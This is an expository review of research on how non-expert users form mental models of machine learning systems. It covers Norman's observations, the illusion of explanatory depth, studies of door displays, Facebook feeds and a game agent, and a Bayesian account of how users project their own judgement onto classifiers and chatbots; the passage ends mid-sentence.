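# How users form mental models of machine learning systems when they are told little about how they work

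## Mental models, learned models and what users cannot see

A mental model is a person's internal account of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does. People hold mental models of thermostats, door locks and banks, and also of machine learning systems. These are programs, such as photo classifiers, music recommenders and chatbots, whose behaviour comes from patterns in large collections of examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most users of these systems are non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning, though many, such as radiologists who use software to read scans, know a great deal about the task itself.

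Developers tell users little about how machine learning systems work, and sometimes could not tell them much more. The explanation gap is the difference between what users want to know about a system and what they have been told or shown. People usually respond by gap-filling, which means replacing the missing information with their own assumptions, often without noticing that they are assumptions. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), a study of people who make pictures with generative AI, cites earlier research showing that users without clear cues tend to adopt simplified "folk" theories, which are good enough for basic use but lead to brittle expectations and poor strategies. Researchers study which assumptions people make, whether confidence in a familiar task makes unsupported assumptions more likely, and what corrects them.

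### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events and guide decisions. His example, as *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts, was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that predicted tides correctly although nothing in it resembled the earth, the moon or the sea. In *Mental Models* (1983), Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by building models that match the structure of a situation, not just its outputs. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to his theory, gives the example of a ball on top of a table. Someone who builds a model of that arrangement can tell from it that the table is underneath the ball without being told.

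Johnson-Laird's mental models are temporary representations in working memory, built for the problem at hand. Researchers who study devices and software mostly use the term for something longer-lasting. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) describes this other tradition, which studies what people know or falsely believe about a domain and how they use those beliefs to understand it and make predictions.

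Designers of technology adopted the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's version of the idea. His 1983 chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguishes four things: the target system, *t*; a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which a teacher or engineer devises to be accurate and complete; the user's own mental model, *M(t)*, which develops through use and need only work; and the researcher's model of that mental model, *C(M(t))*. Studies of users can report only the last of these, which is one reason their methods matter so much.

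From watching people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices, Norman drew six observations:

- Mental models are incomplete.
- People have little ability to "run" them in their heads.
- They are unstable, because people forget details, especially after a time without using the system.
- They lack firm boundaries, so that people mix up similar devices.
- They are "unscientific": people keep up superstitious habits that they know to be unnecessary.
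- They are parsimonious: people will do extra physical work to save themselves some thinking.

The calculator users show several of these at once. All were reasonably experienced with their machines, and all pressed CLEAR before each new problem, often several times, although only one of the three types of calculator needed it. One explained that "sometimes it doesn't register". Norman thought the habit sensible because, with a single rule that works on every calculator, users don't have to remember which machine needs what. His evidence was observation, some of it informal, so the list is better read as well-grounded hypotheses than as measured results.

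### Functional and structural models

A person can know how to use a system without knowing how it produces its results. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) describes two kinds of mental model that human-computer interaction researchers distinguish. A functional, or shallow, model covers what a system is for and how to use it. A structural, or deep, model covers how and why it works.

Home heating shows why the difference between functional and structural models matters. In interviews that Gentner describes, the anthropologist Willett Kempton found two beliefs about the thermostat. Some people thought it was a valve, like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others thought it was a threshold, with the furnace running at one constant rate until the house reaches the set temperature, which is correct for most household systems. Both groups knew that a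 higher setting ends in a warmer house, so their functional models agreed on the main point, but their structural models differed. Kempton compared the two beliefs with thermostat records from real households and found patterns that fitted each. Some families changed the setting twice a day, as the threshold model suggests. Others adjusted it constantly, sometimes to extremely high temperatures. This makes sense only if the thermostat is a valve, and it costs money because it burns a great deal of fuel.

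A correct structural model is most useful when something breaks or changes. Gentner also reports an experiment by David Kieras and Susan Bovair (1984) in which people with a causal model of a simulated device operated it more accurately and diagnosed its malfunctions better than people who knew only the procedure.

### Systems that learn from examples

A programmer who wants software to pick out night photographs can write the rule herself. The program could average the brightness of all the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 and mark the photograph as "night" if the average falls below 50. Anyone who reads the rule knows what the program responds to and can work out where it will fail, for instance on a picture of a dark cellar at noon.

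Telling sheep from goats is much harder to write down. Developers therefore collect photographs, have people label them, and let a training procedure find the rule. Call the photographs x₁ to xₙ and their labels y₁ to yₙ, with 1 for a sheep and 0 for a goat. The system is a function *f* that turns a photograph into a score between 0 and 1. Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, often millions of them. Training searches for the values of θ that make the average error small:

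(1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here L measures how far the score for a photograph lies from its label. The function that training arrives at is the learned model.

This formula contains no terms for horns, wool or ears, so using any pattern in the pixels that goes along with the right label will lower the error. Suppose that 95 of every 100 sheep in the collection stand on green pasture and 95 of every 100 goats on bare rock. A function that responds only to green would label 95% of the photographs correctly, and about 95% of new ones from the same places, but it would be useless in a barn. Green is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers meant the system to learn. The designers know the training procedure exactly and can inspect every number in θ, but those numbers do not read as statements about sheep. Without further tests,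 the designers may not know whether the system responds to the animal or to the grass.

People can understand a system that learns from examples if its model is simple. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write that decision makers can follow a model such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and defend it to shareholders or regulators. They say decision makers cannot do this with deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of calculation.

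### What the user sees

A sheep farmer who tries the classifier sees only the photograph she put in, the word "sheep" that came out, and perhaps a score, such as 0.97. The score is just the learned model's output, though she could easily mistake it for a 97% chance that the answer is right. A model that responds to green could give a goat on a lawn the same score for "sheep".

| Hidden from the user | What she might want to ask |
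|---|---|
| Training data | Which breeds, seasons and places are in the photographs? |
| Labels | Who decided which animal was which, and how carefully? |
| Cues | Does the score depend on the animal or on the ground under it? |
| Error rates | How often does the system fail, and does it fail more on lambs or indoors? |

Users are told little for different reasons. Mueller and colleagues cite computer scientist Ed Felten's distinction between confidentiality, where a company treats its algorithm as a trade secret, and complexity, where the developers understand the algorithm but a layperson could not. In the sheep example, even the developers don't know the answer. With chatbots, it can also be unclear what the target system is. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* points out that an application may contain a general pre-trained model, one or more adapted versions of it and ordinary software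 around them, and that the blurred boundaries between these parts can muddle a user's mental model.

Users learn less from trying the system out than they might expect. Suppose one user thinks the classifier goes by the animal and another thinks it goes by the grass. Both would expect "sheep" for a sheep on pasture and "goat" for a goat on rock. Their predictions differ only for the 5% of photographs that show an animal on the less usual background. A farmer who tries 20 pictures from the same places will meet one such case on average, and has roughly a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of meeting none. If she meets one, she sees a single mistake, which she can easily put down to a bad photograph.

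A user's wrong guess about something they cannot see can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a programmer's files. Programmers use a file named .gitignore to list the files they want left out of a project's shared record. A user who assumes that the agent cannot read those files may send sensitive data to an outside company.

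### Feeling that one understands, and feeling that one can

The illusion of explanatory depth is one possible reason people don't notice that part of a mental model is a guess. It is the tendency to think one understands how something works in more detail than one does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

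People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation from two of the original studies that puts the size of the illusion at *d* = 0.49, about half a standard deviation. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that people asked about cylinder locks, flush toilets or bicycles may come up with only one or two correct components. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, point out that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately, so general overconfidence does not explain the result. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reproduced the basic drop for political policies with a much larger sample than earlier studies.

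Psychologists disagree about what causes the illusion. One proposal, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing its mechanism, and that everyday language encourages the confusion. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. On this view, someone with a good functional model of a device can believe they have a structural one.

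Norman's calculator users doubted their knowledge, which he remarks people often do even when it is complete and correct, while Rozenblit and Keil's participants initially overestimated theirs. The difference may come from the situations they were in. The calculator users were in the middle of a task and could lose a partial result by pressing the wrong key, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first ratings before anything had tested their understanding. Users of a classifier that mostly works are probably closer to Rozenblit and Keil's participants, though this is a conjecture that still needs testing on AI systems.

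Confidence in one's ability differs from confidence in one's explanation. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term self-efficacy in 1977 for a person's belief that they can carry out the actions a result requires. He distinguished it from the expectation that those actions will produce the result. A learner driver may be certain that smooth parking would please the examiner but doubt that she can park smoothly. Self-efficacy also varies by type of task, so a user of an AI system has at least two kinds. Domain self-efficacy is the belief that one can do the task itself well, such as driving, drawing or judging a text. AI self-efficacy is the belief that one can use or understand AI systems well. The sheep farmer may be confident in her ability to judge sheep but unsure about software. Whether her confidence about sheep makes her more likely to fill gaps in what she knows about the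 classifier is an empirical question.

### How researchers measure mental models

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly. Sanchez and colleagues, whose workshop builds partly on a review of 88 studies, sort the methods for studying them into four groups: interviews and open questions; tasks in which participants do the talking, such as thinking aloud or teaching the system to someone else; structured judgments, such as rating scales and prediction tests; and artefacts, such as drawings and sorted cards. Results are hard to compare because each method is based on a different assumption about what a mental model is.

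Prediction tests come closest to measuring what a mental model is for. The researcher shows people new inputs, asks what the system will do, and counts the correct answers. But a wrong model can predict well. If the classifier relies on the grass, a farmer who believes it relies on the animal would still predict 95% of its answers, unless the researcher deliberately includes sheep on rock. Researchers can address this by choosing items on which the rival models disagree. A 1983 experiment on electricity that Gentner describes did this. Some participants thought of current as water flowing through pipes, others as a crowd moving through gates. The water model makes it easier to reason about combinations of batteries, and the crowd model about combinations of resistors. Each group did better on the circuits that suited its model.

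Interviews and thinking aloud can reveal beliefs that the researcher never thought to test. But Gentner explains that many researchers follow interviews with other methods because people often cannot put everything they know into words. Mueller and colleagues warn that experimental procedures tacitly make users explain the system to themselves, so an interview may record a theory that the participant formed while answering. Drawings rely less on words and show which parts a person thinks a system has, but they are less suited to showing when the person expects it to fail.

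Researchers can study users' mental models through records of behaviour, without asking about them. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that the way people play a game with an AI reveals their mental models alongside what they consciously report, and Kempton used thermostat records for the same purpose. But the same action can follow from different beliefs. The four-function calculator in Norman's study needed two presses of CLEAR to empty all its registers, so a user who pressed twice might have known this or might have been acting on superstition.

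Questionnaires reach many people cheaply, but a list of possible answers can put ideas into their heads, and a question such as "How well do you understand this system?" measures only how well people feel they understand it. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered such ratings once they had to explain. Testing understanding requires a task with a right answer. Even then, someone may be able to predict a system's behavior without being able to describe how it works, or the reverse, which is why *Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020), an experiment on explanations of a game-playing agent, treats describing and predicting as separate research questions. Mueller and colleagues see promise in following prediction tasks with interviews. The sheep farmer could rate her understanding at 6 out of 7, or predict 95% of the classifier's answers, without ever having thought of the grass, and any one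 measure alone could miss this.

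## Theories built from watching what a system does

Someone who sees only a system's outputs has to guess at the causes of the patterns she notices, and she relies on each guess until something contradicts it. If the sheep classifier gets three lambs wrong in a row, the farmer may conclude that it does badly on small animals and stop using it for lambs. If all three lambs stood on bare rock, the missing grass explains the mistakes just as well, but she has little reason to look for another explanation once she has one that fits.

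Contradictory evidence does not reliably correct users' theories about a system. Users often keep the main idea and adjust a detail, and sometimes they never see the evidence that would contradict them.

### Six weeks with a door display

*How it Works*, a 2007 field study by Tullio, Dey and colleagues, followed eight office workers who used a machine learning system for six weeks. They worked in a university's human resources department and knew nothing about programming or machine learning. The system estimated how interruptible their four managers were. For three months beforehand, software had asked each manager once an hour how interruptible they were, while recording keyboard and mouse use, window activity, nearby wireless access points and sound. Models trained on these records matched the managers' answers 94% to 98% of the time in cross-validation, which tests models on records held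 back from training.

A screen outside each manager's office showed the current estimate as a colour between red and green. Four of the workers saw only the colour, while the other four also saw up to three of the signals that had contributed most to the estimate, such as talking in the room. The researchers interviewed everyone five times, once before the screens went up and then roughly once a week. Each time they asked what the system sensed, which signals mattered most and how it combined them.

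Before the study, the workers had decided whether to interrupt a manager by looking at whether the door was open, listening for voices and sometimes checking the online calendar. The system could not detect whether the door was open or whether the manager was in the room, and it could not read the calendar's entries. Yet the calendar was among the signals that workers most often thought it used. They also named talking and keyboard or mouse activity, which did matter for most of the managers.

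The workers' beliefs about the sensors improved over the weeks only because they named fewer wrong ones. On average, they named 2.1 correct sensors in the first week and 2.0 in the last, while the total number they named fell. One worker ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", which was correct but not based on any evidence about the system. Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw no change on the screen and decided that the system did not use sound. The test was sensible, but her conclusion was wrong. The estimate depended on several signals at once, so one trial could not rule out any of them.

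Beliefs about how the system combined its signals hardly moved. Tullio and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type of model | Workers | How they thought the display worked |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to average | 3 | The system compares current activity with levels it has recorded in the past. |
| Simple rules | 2 | The system runs through yes-or-no checks, such as whether the manager is on the phone. |
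| Prioritised cases | 2 | The system recognises an activity, such as checking email, and looks up how important it is. |
| Remote control | 1 | The manager sets the colour by hand. |

The three workers who thought in averages came closest to the truth. Two of them had seen only the colour, and across the group, the extra information about signals did not visibly change the type of model workers held. Workers who learned of an unfamiliar signal from the screen one week had usually stopped mentioning it by the next week.

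The worker who believed in a remote control kept this wrong model by using it to explain each observation that could have counted against it. The worker doubted that a computer could judge something as subtle as interruptibility, and concluded that a human must be doing it. When the screen showed red although the manager was free, the worker supposed that she had finished her task but not yet pressed the key. The worker took the signals listed on the screen to be the manager's reasons for choosing the colour.

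Tullio and colleagues had expected workers to revise their models as they gained experience and talked to one another, but the workers rarely discussed the system, and some worried that doing so would be cheating. They also had little need for an accurate model. People reported relying on the display to decide whether to interrupt in only nine of the 43 short surveys they filled in at the doors. Several workers said at the end that they had little confidence in their own account, so they may have kept it because they had no better one. The study shows that weeks of ordinary use can leave a mistaken model intact, but it is too limited to show how common any of these models is, because it had only eight participants and the researchers had deliberately frozen the system after training.

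### Feeds that hide their own evidence

The office workers could look through the door and compare the manager with the colour, but a person reading a social media feed sees only the posts the system selected, so they lack the evidence that would reveal the selection.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users from in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly resemble the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend named Sarah had shared a public post, and whether it would appear in their own News Feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed and believed that it contained every post from their friends.

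These users had noticed that they missed posts, and blamed it on scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. The researchers then showed them FeedVis, a program that displayed everything their friends had posted beside what the feed had shown. Seven people discovered that friends they had thought were inactive had been posting all along. A few had believed that such friends had left Facebook, and some had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close. This kind of gap-filling is hard to detect because the users had already explained the missing posts by their own habits or their friends' behavior, and did not feel that anything was unexplained.

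Users who knew that Facebook filtered their feed opened the site 27 times a day on average, against 7 times for those who did not know. All of them posted at least occasionally and had tried to adjust their feed through the settings. They had not been on Facebook noticeably longer than the others, nor did they have more friends or a larger share of posts hidden from them. Twelve of the 15 users who knew about the filter had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that hundreds of friends post too much for any feed to show.

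Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need active engagement to discover an algorithm without outside help. But suspicion may also lead to engagement, since someone who already suspects a filter has more reason to look in the settings. The clearest evidence for their reading comes from the seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group. Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached, which ordinary users never saw, and all seven knew about the filter.

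The 62.5% figure comes from a small group studied more than a decade ago, before arguments about "the algorithm" became common, and would be a poor estimate of awareness today. The more durable finding is that people used the feed daily for years without realizing from what it showed them that it was filtered.

Researchers call informal explanations like these folk theories. Participants using FeedVis proposed reasons why the feed showed some posts and not others, and *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016) describes ten such theories. Some people thought the feed favoured friends they interacted with, others that it balanced different types of friends, and others that it was random. People act on such theories whether or not they are true. Eslami and colleagues cite teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked commercial words higher. They also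 cite users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, though the pictures filled the feed because they were popular with other users.

Users can form folk theories about a system before they have seen any of its outputs. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by an algorithm, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), analysed 102,827 of these tweets, coding 10,050 by hand and training a classifier to label the rest. In the hand-coded set, 23% of tweets contained some theory about the algorithm. Only 31% of those named a criterion it might use, such as a post's popularity, Twitter's own interests or relevance to the reader. The others treated the algorithm as an outside force that would change the timeline somehow,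 as the opposite of chronological order, or as a copy of another platform.

These theories look much vaguer than those interviewers collected from Facebook users, probably in part because an angry tweet has little room to explain a mechanism and nobody was asking for one. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) prompted people without long interviews. They collected metaphors for Twitter and the Facebook News Feed from 3,375 people, then grouped the metaphors into underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that go together.

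### Fourteen predictions with no explanation

Interviews and tweets show what people believe, but not how well those beliefs predict a system's behaviour. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) measured how well people could predict what a system would do. Their 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game, controlling a tank that had to attack one of four objects on each map. The agent had learned the game across 30,000 rounds of play by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's choices according to the points they earn.

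For each of 14 decisions, participants saw the game map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. One group then saw only the agent's choice and its effect on the game. A second group also saw maps showing which objects had influenced the agent, a third also saw bars showing the points it predicted for each option, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. After the last decision, everyone described in their own words how the agent worked.

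The group given no explanations did well on some of the 14 decisions. At least 75% of them predicted correctly on each of four decisions, and they were the most accurate of the four groups on three others. The group given both kinds of explanation was the least accurate on those three, apparently because they tried to take too much into account.

Nearly everyone failed to predict some of the agent's other decisions. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map, and it sometimes attacked a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. Except when a lone tank made the choice obvious, no group scored above 25% in these situations, the rate expected from guessing among four objects. Many participants expected the agent to attack the tank because it threatened a friendly city. They were projecting onto the agent a reason that would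 be good for a human player.

The answers of one participant who received no explanations show how a rule of thumb can be mistaken for understanding. On the sixth decision, this person expected the agent to attack the enemy with the least health, and was right. On a map with a tank, the same person again cited low health, along with the threat to the city, and was wrong. The designers described the agent as generally preferring large, healthy targets, so the first correct prediction came from a rule that contradicted the agent's usual preference.

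Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, even though participants saw the right answer immediately after each one. The decisions varied so much in difficulty that some learning could have gone unnoticed. Still, immediate feedback did not noticeably correct participants' mental models within a two-hour session.

The groups differed more clearly in their written descriptions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four basic facts about the agent: that it acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large and healthy targets. They made small additions and deductions for finer points. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who had seen none (p = 0.005), and the published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points. Scores varied widely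 within each group, with a standard deviation of about 31. Among those who saw no explanations, people with a background in gaming or engineering tended to write better descriptions. These participants seem to have relied on what they already knew about games and machines to interpret the agent's moves.

So the group without explanations was weaker at describing the agent but, on several decisions, better at predicting it.

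### What users see first

Two people can watch the same system and judge it differently because they see its successes and failures in a different order. If the farmer's first pictures show sheep on pasture, she will probably come to trust the classifier and treat a later mistake in the barn as a fluke. If they show sheep in the barn, she may dismiss it before seeing what it does well. Psychologists call this effect of early information anchoring.

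In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), Nourani, Roy and colleagues describe an experiment on anchoring that they first presented in 2020. University students played inspectors working for a restaurant owner and checked whether cooks in videos had followed nine kitchen rules. They could query a system that recognised objects and actions in the videos. The system was good at detecting what some rules required and poor at detecting what others did. Half the students began with rules that showed the system's strengths, and half with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Within each half, only some students saw explanations of the system's answers. The analysis covered 110 students, with 26 to 29 in each of the four groups.

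Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes in judging the rules, but they underestimated the system's accuracy on the things it detected well and were less sure of those estimates. Students who saw the strengths first judged the strengths more accurately but made more mistakes in the task, which the researchers attribute to relying on the system too much. Each effect was modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores.

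Students who saw the system's strengths first were better only at estimating those strengths, although Nourani and colleagues describe them as having the better mental model. The groups did not differ in how well they judged the system's weaknesses or predicted what it would detect in a particular video frame. Students got about 60% of those predictions right with or without explanations, little better than guessing. The order seems to have changed their general opinion of the system without helping either group predict what it would do in a given case.

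Among students who saw no explanations, those who saw the system's strengths first were also more confident in their predictions about individual frames, though no more accurate. The main task took about 20 minutes, so the experiment cannot show how long a first impression lasts. Nourani and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while late errors reduced it only temporarily.

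### When a rough model is enough

Most of the people in these studies managed to use the systems despite not fully understanding them. Facebook was using close to 100,000 factors to choose posts at the time of the 2015 study, more than any user could have kept track of. Many of the users who knew about the filter had noticed that visiting a friend's page or commenting on their posts tended to bring more posts from that friend. This is a functional model rather than a structural one. Two to six months after the study, 21 of the 30 participants who answered a follow-up said that they had begun to manage their feed through the settings or by changing how they interacted with friends. The researchers did not check whether these efforts worked.

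Tullio and colleagues draw on Neville Moray's theory that experienced machine operators also use a simplified model, which combines several inputs into one idea and covers most of what the machine does. DeVito and colleagues make the related point that people can use folk theories in place of technical knowledge when they decide how to respond to a system.

Schulz argues in *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models* that research in Norman's tradition puts the developer's view of a system above the user's. He thinks the media scholar Taina Bucher's term "algorithmic imaginary" helps correct this. The term covers how people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and what those ideas make possible. Schulz's objection is fair when researchers mark users down for not knowing a mechanism they have no use for. It is weaker against tests of whether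 users can predict a system's behavior, because users themselves want to know what the system will do next.

A rough model works best when the cases are familiar and a mistake does little harm and is quickly discovered. An office worker who misreads a door display can look through the door, and a viewer who gets a poor film recommendation loses a few minutes. On the easier decisions in the game experiment, a simple rule about enemies and their health was enough, and extra information sometimes made predictions worse.

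The same model works poorly in unusual cases, because a user who has learned a rule from ordinary cases cannot tell where it stops applying. The participants who expected an attack on the tank discovered this.

Rough models are also a poor guide to when to overrule a system. That decision depends on knowing where the system is weak, and the students in the kitchen experiment could not predict the system's answers to individual frames much better than chance. Rough models do not help much with diagnosing a fault either, because that requires some idea of the mechanism. They can also be wrong without the user finding out, if the system does not show what it leaves out. The Facebook user who took a friend's silence for coldness never saw a post that contradicted this theory.

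## Assuming the system decides as one would oneself

The people who expected the agent in the tank game to protect a friendly city were projecting. Projecting means assuming that a system makes decisions the way you or another person would, or that it finds the same tasks hard. People can quickly fill in a missing explanation this way, because anyone who can do a task already has some idea of how to do it.

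### How people and classifiers sort pictures

In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) calls the expectation that an AI system's intelligence works like human intelligence cognitive anthropomorphism. The idea extends work by Clifford Nass and colleagues, who argued that people treat computers socially, much as they treat one another. Mueller thinks that users also apply what they know of human perception and reasoning to AI, and that this often misleads them. To show where this happens, he compares decades of research on how people categorize things with the behaviour of image classifiers, including several that he and his colleagues had tested.

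| Situation | People | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a new category | Fewer than ten examples can be enough. | Training usually takes many examples. |
| An object in outline, turned round or on an unusual background | They usually recognise it, because they work out its three-dimensional shape. | Accuracy often suffers. |
| A blurred picture | They can often tell that a shape is a person, though not the person's age. | Accuracy can fall sharply. |
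| A picture from the past | They can recognise thousands of pictures after seeing each once. | A classifier can mislabel a picture from its own training data. |

People and classifiers also differ in how specific their answers are. Most people call a pair of needle-nose pliers "pliers", which is more specific than "tool" but leaves out the type. Many classifiers learn from a standard set of 1,000 categories that includes more than 100 types of dog but has no category for "dog". Such a classifier has to give an unfamiliar dog the name of some breed, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". A person who gave that answer would probably know about breeds and have grounds for ruling out the others, whereas the classifier gives it only because that label got the highest score.

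Mueller argues from known differences between people and systems and does not test users. His examples come from the classifiers of 2020, so they are a poor guide to what current systems get wrong. But his argument requires only that people and systems differ somewhere that users don't expect. He also cites a more favourable view from Bos and colleagues (2019), who proposed that thinking of a system as humanlike can be an effective way to start building a mental model. That is reasonable as long as the person and the system mostly give the same answers, as the sheep farmer and her classifier do.

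### A formula for projection

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) expresses projection as a formula for what people expect a classifier to answer. In this theory, a user who has not yet seen an explanation expects the system to answer as she would. If she then sees one, she compares it with the explanation she would have given herself, and her expectation shifts towards the answer that the system's explanation fits better.

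The explanations in their theory are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier. The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

- x is the picture, c is a possible answer, such as "goat", and e is the saliency map that the user sees.
- P(c | x), the prior, is how likely the user thinks it is that the system will answer c before she sees the map. By the first step of the theory, it comes from her own judgement of the picture.
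- p(e | c, x), the likelihood, measures how well the map fits answer c in her eyes.
- P(c | e, x), the posterior, is how likely she thinks answer c is after seeing the map.
- The sum runs over every possible answer c′, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on how closely the map resembles the one she would have drawn:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − s))

Here s is the similarity between the map she sees and the map she would draw to justify answer c. It runs from 0, when the highlighted regions do not overlap, to 1, when the maps match. The positive number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge, and is the only quantity Yang and colleagues had to fit to their data. They took the exponential shape from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less alike.

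Suppose that the farmer looks at a photograph of a goat on a lawn. She sees a goat, and puts the chance that the classifier will say "goat" at 0.8 and "sheep" at 0.2. The saliency map highlights the grass. To justify "goat" she would have circled the horns and beard, so the similarity for that answer is only 0.2. To justify "sheep" she would have circled the lawn and part of the body, since she can think of no other reason to call this animal a sheep, and the similarity is 0.7. With λ set at 4 for illustration, the calculation is:

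- "Goat": the likelihood is 4 · exp(−3.2) ≈ 0.16, and multiplying by the prior of 0.8 gives 0.13.
- "Sheep": the likelihood is 4 · exp(−1.2) ≈ 1.20, and multiplying by the prior of 0.2 gives 0.24.

The new probability of "goat" is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.24), or about 0.35. The farmer now expects the classifier to say "sheep".

Another farmer might never suspect the grass, and would circle parts of the animal to justify either answer. If the similarity is 0.2 for both answers, the two likelihoods are equal, so he still puts the chance of "goat" at 0.8. Under the theory, a saliency map changes a user's prediction only if she can connect what it highlights with one answer more than with another. A map that exposes a shortcut may therefore not change her prediction if she could not have imagined the shortcut.

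A user who sees no explanation of the system's decisions, and assumes it decides as she would, will predict the answer she would give herself. She will therefore be right exactly when the system agrees with her. If she is good at the task, she will usually predict its correct answers but often miss its mistakes, which are what she most needs to foresee.

### Testing the formula

Yang and colleagues tested their theory with 89 pictures, of which a standard classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. For each picture, participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given. One label was correct. If the classifier had labelled the picture wrongly, the other label was its wrong answer. Otherwise, the other was a label that the classifier easily confused with the correct one.

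The 41 participants who saw no explanation expected the classifier to be right on 73% of trials, though it was right on only 34% of the pictures. The published regression implies that they predicted its answer correctly for about 86% of the pictures it got right, but only 33% of those it got wrong. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Another 46 participants, who saw saliency maps, did better on the classifier's mistakes, at about 47%, and slightly worse on its correct answers, at about 83%. So the maps weakened the expectation that the classifier would be right, but predictions of its mistakes were still less accurate than guessing.

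To calculate the likelihoods, the researchers asked other people to circle the parts of each picture that mattered for one label or the other. The formula's predictions closely matched those of the participants who saw maps, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

That figure is weaker evidence about how people read explanations than it looks, because the researchers took the prior from the group that saw no maps, and that group's answers to the same pictures would probably have predicted a good deal by themselves. A better test is whether adding the likelihood improves the predictions. The full formula's average squared error was 0.014 lower than that of the prior alone (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The full formula also predicted more accurately than a version that replaced the similarity measure with a plain count of differences between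 pixels.

The evidence for the first step of the theory is more ambiguous. People who expect a classifier to give the correct label may be projecting their own judgement, or they may believe that classifiers are accurate. Because the pictures were easy for people to label, both explanations lead to nearly the same predictions, and Yang and colleagues did not compare participants' predictions with their own labels. Separating the two explanations requires a task on which people disagree and there is no correct answer.

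### Choices without a right answer

Decisions about money meet that requirement, because how much to risk or give away depends on what a person wants. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment from January 2025 with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made choices in nine problems about risk, waiting for a payment, sharing with a stranger and playing against others. They then predicted what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on behalf of a human user in those nine problems and a new one. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average choice.

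| Problem | Average own choice | Average prediction for the chatbot | Chatbot's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both lose if both do | 57% | 51% | 10% |

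In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the chatbot's. On a scale from 0 (the prediction matched the average human choice) to 1 (it matched the chatbot's choice), the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. He and colleagues call this tendency anthropomorphic projection. In the betting problem in the table, people expected the chatbot to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet far less.

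Averages cannot show whether each person expected the chatbot to choose like people in general or like herself. To measure self-projection, the researchers fitted a line for each problem:

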